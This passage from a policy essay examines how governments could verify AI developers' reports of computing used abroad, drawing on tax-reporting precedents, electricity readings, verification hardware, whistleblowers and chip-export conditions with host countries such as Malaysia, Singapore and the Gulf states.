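The developer could reply that its cooling system is inefficient. If each working chip accounted for 1.9 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the reported 120 million chip-hours would explain the whole electricity bill. That would require cooling and other equipment to use about half as much electricity as the servers do at full power. This would be wasteful for a modern AI data centre, but officials would need to rule it out before accusing the developer.

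Smaller omissions are much harder to find in a yearly bill. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 7 million H100-hours at the same utilisation and adds about 7 GWh, less than 3% of the site's yearly consumption. Officials could miss the run if their estimate of the power each working chip draws were wrong by 3%. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is about the limits of this kind of evidence.

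Daily or hourly electricity readings would help because they show when the chips were busy. During the 100 days of training, the site would have used 84 GWh. If the developer claimed the chips were idle throughout that period, officials would expect only 24 GWh.

An American regulator could order the developer to produce its Japanese subsidiary's electricity bills, then ask the Japanese government to confirm them with the power company. This would be less likely to work in Norway, where the bill goes to the operator and may cover dozens of customers.

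### What the chips were doing

Even with perfect meters, officials would know only that the chips in Japan had run for an extra 60 million hours. The developer might have used them to train a model or generate synthetic data, which could count towards a model's training compute, or to forecast the weather, which wouldn't.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes devices that could be added to existing data centres to measure each chip's energy use and its communication with other chips, and to detect tampering. The devices could send their readings to a remote inspector, but they couldn't reveal what the chips were computing. The total number of chip-hours would therefore be among the easiest figures in a compute report to check, and the split between training and other uses would be among the hardest.

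Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors have to establish that a developer described its declared work accurately, and that it did no other work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

One proposal combines power readings with spot checks. Suppose the developer now admits to all 180 million chip-hours in Japan but says it used them all to answer users' queries. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust and check that the results match. They would also calculate how much computing all the declared work should have needed. If the total was 120 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the other 60 million.

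The method isn't ready. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to predict the power a particular job should draw and how to recognise code or data designed to mislead inspectors during the rerun. Inspectors would also need computers that both sides trusted, since developers won't hand over a valuable model that could then be copied.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, proposes recording a fingerprint and a time for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different code. If an inspector later asks about a certain week, the developer has to show that its declared work matches that week's fingerprints. The paper doesn't address how to find undeclared data centres.

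### Checks that could start now

Researchers disagree about how much a regulator could check today. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that inspectors can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount and location of a developer's computing and how it is split between training and answering users. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Countries would have to install special equipment in data centres and build a jointly inspected facility that could analyse sensitive data without exposing it.

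Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors would have to prove, and to whom. Harack and colleagues consider agreements between states that may not trust each other, and they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. They expect that a government would learn only the broad outline of another country's investment in chips and power if that country didn't cooperate.

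A developer's home regulator could check a compute report more easily than a rival government could, because it can question the developer's executives and read its contracts. Most of the report concerns quantities and places, so the regulator could check much of it without finding out what each model was for. Checking is harder when a foreign company runs the data centre, because the regulator then has to rely on that company or the host government.

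Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider six ways to verify AI agreements. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and work by intelligence agencies. Governments could introduce these with relatively little preparation. The other three would use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that someone determined to cheat could get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

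Whistleblowers would be especially useful for computing abroad. An engineer at the developer's American headquarters may know about the runs in Norway and Malaysia even if neither host country sends any data. A run on 100,000 chips also needs many people to plan, fund and operate it. But Baker and colleagues caution that the method's success is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A regulator would have to protect employees who came forward, including those at foreign subsidiaries.

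New hardware could give stronger evidence. Chips that securely logged their own activity would offer the most detailed view, but companies might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough. Network devices and sensors could be easier to add to existing data centres, although the best network devices would require changes to the equipment around the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says experts disagree about how hard it would be to develop verification hardware that rival states could rely on, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

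Devices attached to known data centres can't detect secret ones. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), governments would probably know about nearly all large clusters under an international agreement, but might miss small secret ones. This gap would seriously weaken an agreement that restricts research, because researchers can test new training methods on relatively few chips. It matters less for a compute report, which is mainly about large amounts of computing. A hidden site with 500 H100s could supply 4.4 million chip-hours a year, or 1% of what the developer in the example used.

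### Where to send the auditors

In the Danish experiment, audits and threats of audits changed only what people reported about income that nobody else had reported. A home regulator with a small staff should therefore concentrate on computing that has no independent operator. In the example, that is the computing at the developer's own sites in Japan and the United States and at the joint venture in the Emirates, which the developer partly owns. The regulator can leave Norway and Malaysia until later if the operators' figures agree with the developer's.

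The regulator could begin with the invoices, electricity bills and internal records of chip use held at the developer's headquarters. It would also need the power to impose a large fine, because a penalty of $1 million would hardly matter to a developer whose chips for the whole run would cost about $600 million to rent at $2.50 an hour each. Collecting the fine should be fairly simple, since the parent company is in the regulator's own country.

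Some questions can only be settled on site, such as whether the Japanese data centre has 25,000 chips or 40,000. American officials have no right to enter a building in Japan and count them. They would need the Japanese government's permission, or Japanese inspectors would have to count the chips for them.

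## Would the countries that host data centres take part?

At least one host government has already let American officials inspect a data centre company. In June 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checked equipment, documents and chip use at Megaspeed in Singapore. When the United States tightened its chip export rules in November 2026, Singapore's prime minister said his government could facilitate more of these checks, as Tham reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them.

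Singapore has a clear reason to help, because it wants to keep buying American chips. But one visit settled little, and seventeen months later the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies over the risk that they would divert chips, according to Wong Pei Ting's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). A reporting system would also require more of a host than an occasional inspection does, because the host would need a law that makes operators report regularly on customers who are not under suspicion.

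### What each party gains and risks

Most governments that receive country-by-country tax reports can use them to collect more tax. In the invented case, country A collected an extra €12.5 million after its auditors used the report to find the royalty. Norway would earn nothing from learning that 25,000 chips near Oslo were part of a larger training run. Host countries are more like the tax havens, which gained no tax revenue by joining and risked losing business.

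| Party | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Home government | A full picture of its developers' computing | Developers may resist or leave |
| Host country | Warning of sensitive projects; better electricity planning | Customers who want secrecy |
| Operator | Evidence that its customers are legitimate | Compliance costs |
| Developer | One form instead of several | Leaks about its plans and sites |
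| Armed forces | Very little | Exposure of secret work |

Reports could also protect hosts and operators from blame. Baker and colleagues ask how to decide whether the cloud company or its customer was responsible for breaking an international rule, and suggest reporting requirements as an answer. An operator that had promptly reported a suspicious customer would have a good defence.

Malaysia, for example, has a lot of investment at stake. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to avoid policies that would drive away either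 American or Chinese companies.

A tax-style system would not force Malaysia to choose between the United States and China. American developers would report to the US government and Chinese developers to the Chinese government. If Malaysian data centre operators also reported, Malaysia would send each customer's figures to the country where the customer's ultimate parent is based. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would receive figures on the other country's customers.

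Limiting each country's reports to its own companies makes the system easier for hosts to accept, but less attractive to the United States, which has the most influence over them. American officials have used that influence mainly to limit China's access to chips, and they may not want to use it to get reports that cover only American companies.

### Chips in place of dollars

The American law FATCA worked because foreign banks needed access to the US financial market. Data centres need advanced chips, most of which are American designs, so the US government could make disclosure a condition of supplying the chips.

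The United States has already attached reporting requirements to chip exports to the Gulf. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) dates the approval to November 2025.

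If a GB300 is only as fast as Nvidia's older B200, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 79,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, well above California's threshold.

The department's statement doesn't explain what the companies must report. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests that the US publicise the requirements. American officials already receive something close to an operator's compute report if the requirements include each customer's chip-hours, but something more like export records if they cover only security and the location of the chips.

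Chips provide less lasting leverage than the 30% withholding tax did. A bank that refused to report would lose part of its American income every year, but a country that stopped reporting after 25,000 chips had arrived would still have them. The United States could threaten to withhold the next generation, but that threat is strong only as long as new chips are much better than old ones. The November rule adds some pressure because it also covers changes in how data centres use chips they already have.

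American policy has also been unstable, so a host country that dislikes a US condition may reasonably wait to see if it lasts. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule after four months. In March 2026, officials were circulating a draft rule that would have required foreign buyers to get US licences. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), the draft was at odds with President Trump's willingness to export sensitive technology.

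The reaction to the draft also shows how people in China might view a reporting condition. An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, argued that the draft's rules for small purchases would draw scattered demand for computing into "a comprehensive U.S. regulatory network". Under the draft, projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed the US government's approval before anyone could apply for an export licence.

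Too much pressure could encourage buyers to look for other suppliers. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warns that relying on restrictions may alienate allies, some of which already want computing that doesn't depend on the United States. Egan recommends offering partners chips and useful AI applications along with security requirements. The planned agreement with the Emirates would let them import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A reporting duty would be a small burden compared with going without that many chips.

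### What Malaysia has accepted

Malaysia's response to the November rule gives some idea of what a host country will tolerate. The United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and related companies, seven in all, with three listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry then arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve any of the seven, according to Mustaffa. The ministry said Malaysia would not let anyone use it to get around export controls.

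A week later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. But he said it would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets.

Anwar was talking about chip production, so his statement is only indirect evidence about reporting. Still, the principle fits the tax-style system quite well. Malaysia would let the American government set terms for American companies, and a home regulator would be doing roughly that if it required its own developers to file. A demand that Malaysia report its Chinese customers to Washington would go beyond what that principle allows.

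### Certifying countries

An early proposal would have made access to chips depend on a country's rules in general. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) called for an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. Certified countries could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or to import products made with AI from them.

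Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It can't punish a country that fails, but the US aviation authority can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the agency's standards.

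Under one version of the proposal, certified countries would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. This resembles third-party reporting in tax, but the proposal goes much further by also licensing developers and models.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if it has written the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often hesitate to punish one another because each would rather leave the burden to someone else. If the restrictions were already law, a government would have to act to avoid enforcing them. But fewer countries might join at the start, and if one large market left, others could weaken their rules in response.

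The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do so. The tax system has no full equivalent of this service, which has kept some poorer countries out of the exchange of country-by-country reports. A host country with one large data centre and no AI regulator might find the service useful.

Three years later, no such organisation exists. Governments have created voluntary arrangements instead, and the United States has set its own conditions for chips. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 14 of its 20 jurisdictions as members of the OECD's Global Partnership on AI and 16 as supporters of the G7's Hiroshima process. Those groups could discuss a standard for compute reports, but countries have not had to make their operators report anything in order to join.

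Researchers have started to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether a country has signed an agreement with another country on regulating AI and whether it reviews AI services from abroad. A low grade has no consequences for trade. The EU's list of tax havens got results partly because governments wanted to stay off it, and a list of countries that refuse to report computing would need to matter to governments in a similar way.

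Countries might agree on certification more easily if it covered only disclosure, because they would not have to settle which AI models are safe. Inspectors could check whether a host country requires operators to report large customers, sends the data to the right governments and keeps it confidential. The OECD checks much the same things in its tax reviews of 142 jurisdictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that peer review of this kind, modelled on the rules against money laundering, could align national laws on cloud customers without a formal treaty.

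### If a host refuses

A host country's refusal to take part would do less damage than refusals did in banking, because the developer would still have to file a report in its home country. If the Emirates sent no data, the US regulator would lose only a way to check the developer's report that it used 60 million chip-hours there.

The home government could recover some of that check by allowing developers to rent large numbers of chips only from operators that agree to confirm the hours directly to the regulator. The developer would consent to this in the contract, which should remove most objections about customer confidentiality. This is a hypothetical counterpart to local filing in tax.

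Such a rule would give the host a reason to take part. If Malaysia prohibited its operators from confirming the figures, American developers would have to rent elsewhere, so Malaysia would lose business by refusing to take part rather than by joining. The rule would work less well in the Emirates, where the developer owns half of the joint venture that runs the chips and could influence what the venture confirms.

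### Security and trade secrets

A list of the sites where a company trains its most advanced models would be valuable to spies, competitors and armed forces. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would check the data, how they would keep it secure and whether collecting it would violate companies' proprietary interests. They expect some companies to resist even if the information is not especially sensitive.

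Even if each host received only its own figures and the group's exact total, hosts that compared figures could work out how much computing the developer used elsewhere. In the four-country example, the hosts have 60, 180, 60 and 60 million chip-hours, which add up to 360 million. Subtracting this from the group's 440 million would show that the developer used 80 million somewhere else. If the regulator gave the total as "400 to 500 million", the hosts could only tell that the remainder was between 40 and 140 million.

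A competitor would gain much more from learning about a training run in progress than from learning about it a year later. The developer could therefore report to its home regulator every quarter, while hosts received their figures annually. A host with an urgent security concern could ask for them sooner.

Trager and colleagues would have governments inspect their own leading developers, since an international inspector might learn how to build the models. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency protected intelligence from its members by making staff sign confidentiality agreements, letting only a few people see the material and punishing leaks. They think similar procedures would help with AI but would not persuade governments to share everything.

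Military computing would need an exemption from the exchange between governments, but developers would still report it at home. If the developer does secret work for the Pentagon on its chips in Japan, it could report those hours to a cleared office in the US government, which would remove them before sending anything to Japan. A government could abuse the exemption by calling a commercial training run military, and its partners would have trouble finding out, though its own regulator would still know.

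Some developers may object less than expected. Bernabei and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once asked the US Senate for an American-led international agency to verify computing. But a company can support an agency in principle and still oppose having to report how many chips it rents in Malaysia. Developers would have more reason to cooperate if their main competitors had to report the same figures.

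### Working without a treaty

Computing has no equivalent of the multilateral tax convention, and negotiating one could take too long. Bernabei and colleagues recall that the United States proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. President Eisenhower restarted the effort with a speech in 1953, but the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency was not agreed until 1956 and came into force in 1957. The leading AI developers could train many generations of models in 11 years.

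A home government can start without a treaty by requiring its parent companies to file. In the example, the United States could also check much of the report without foreign help. The developer's own sites in the United States and Japan account for 260 million of the 440 million chip-hours, and the parent can produce the records for those sites.

Agreements with individual hosts could come next. Because most leading developers are American or Chinese, the United States could cover 20 hosts with 20 agreements, rather than the 190 needed for 20 countries to all exchange data with one another. It already exchanges country-by-country tax reports through bilateral agreements. A natural place to raise the subject would be its talks with Singapore about continued access to American technology, which began the day after BIS announced the November rule.

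Trager and colleagues observe that governments and private groups have set up several important international bodies without treaties, including the one that manages internet domain names. An informal arrangement is enough for countries to agree on a common form or review each other's laws, but it may not be enough for them to share confidential company records. Each host would probably need either a domestic law that permits the transfer or the customer's consent.

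### Whether computing would move

Developers could move their computing to countries that send no data, much as some bank customers moved their deposits to havens without treaties. They would gain less than those customers did, because the parent company would still have to report the computing. To avoid filing altogether, a developer would have to put its ultimate parent in a country with no reporting law. Even then, under a fallback rule like the one in tax reporting, the United States could require the developer's American subsidiary to file for the whole group.

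Chips are also harder to move than money, because a developer can't use them without a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in countries that cooperate. But they list getting commitments from every country with large data centres as one of the problems still unsolved.

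Rented computing can move much faster, because customers can switch to a data centre that already exists. Southeast Asia may soon provide a test. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" under the new American rule. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the November rule restricts customers. A reporting duty should drive away far fewer of them, because it would only require information about them.

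Trade records are a poor guide to where chips end up. Tham cites figures for 2025 showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of its chips, because companies bill sales there and ship the chips elsewhere. The company named in a record also may not be the one using the chips. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the blacklisted companies, ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

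The concentration of chip supply may not last. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund. If Chinese chips become good enough and plentiful enough to export, a host country could refuse American conditions and buy from China. China could then be in the same position as the United States in banking, outside the common system and too powerful for others to pressure.

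### Who would have to join

None of the governments below is known to have taken a position on country-by-country compute reports, so their behaviour on chips and AI rules is the best available guide.

The United States matters most because it is home to many leading developers and is the main source of chip designs. A reporting law there would be useful even if no other country joined. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. But the rule is aimed at Chinese customers, and its purpose would have to change for it to become a disclosure system for American customers.

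In the example, Norway, Malaysia and the Emirates would be the most useful partners. Each would help the US regulator check another 60 million of the developer's chip-hours, or 14% of the total. Gulf governments have accepted reporting conditions on their companies in return for chips, which makes them more promising partners than their reputation for secrecy suggests. But Gulf investors have also used state wealth to buy stakes in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings, and a government that owns part of a data centre is not a neutral source of information about it.

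The European Union would benefit more from receiving other countries' reports than from collecting reports from its own companies. The European Commission relies on developers to tell it when a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. If Washington shared its reports, the Commission could look for developers that had enough compute to reach the threshold but had not notified it. But Europeans may distrust a system that depends on American goodwill. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's order on AI, which included reporting duties, helped reinforce "American dominance".

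China is the hardest case. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that a treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. That is persuasive for a treaty that limits training, because neither country would accept a limit that its rival could ignore. Disclosure to a home regulator doesn't depend on reciprocity in the same way. The United States could learn what American developers do in Malaysia whether or not China collected figures from its own companies.

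The United States and China are unlikely to exchange information with each other for now. China would have little reason to tell Washington where its companies rent chips while the United States is trying to cut off their access. Host countries could still send Chinese companies' figures to Beijing, and Malaysia might insist on treating both powers alike. American officials would then have to accept that a system they had helped to build also supplied information to the Chinese government.
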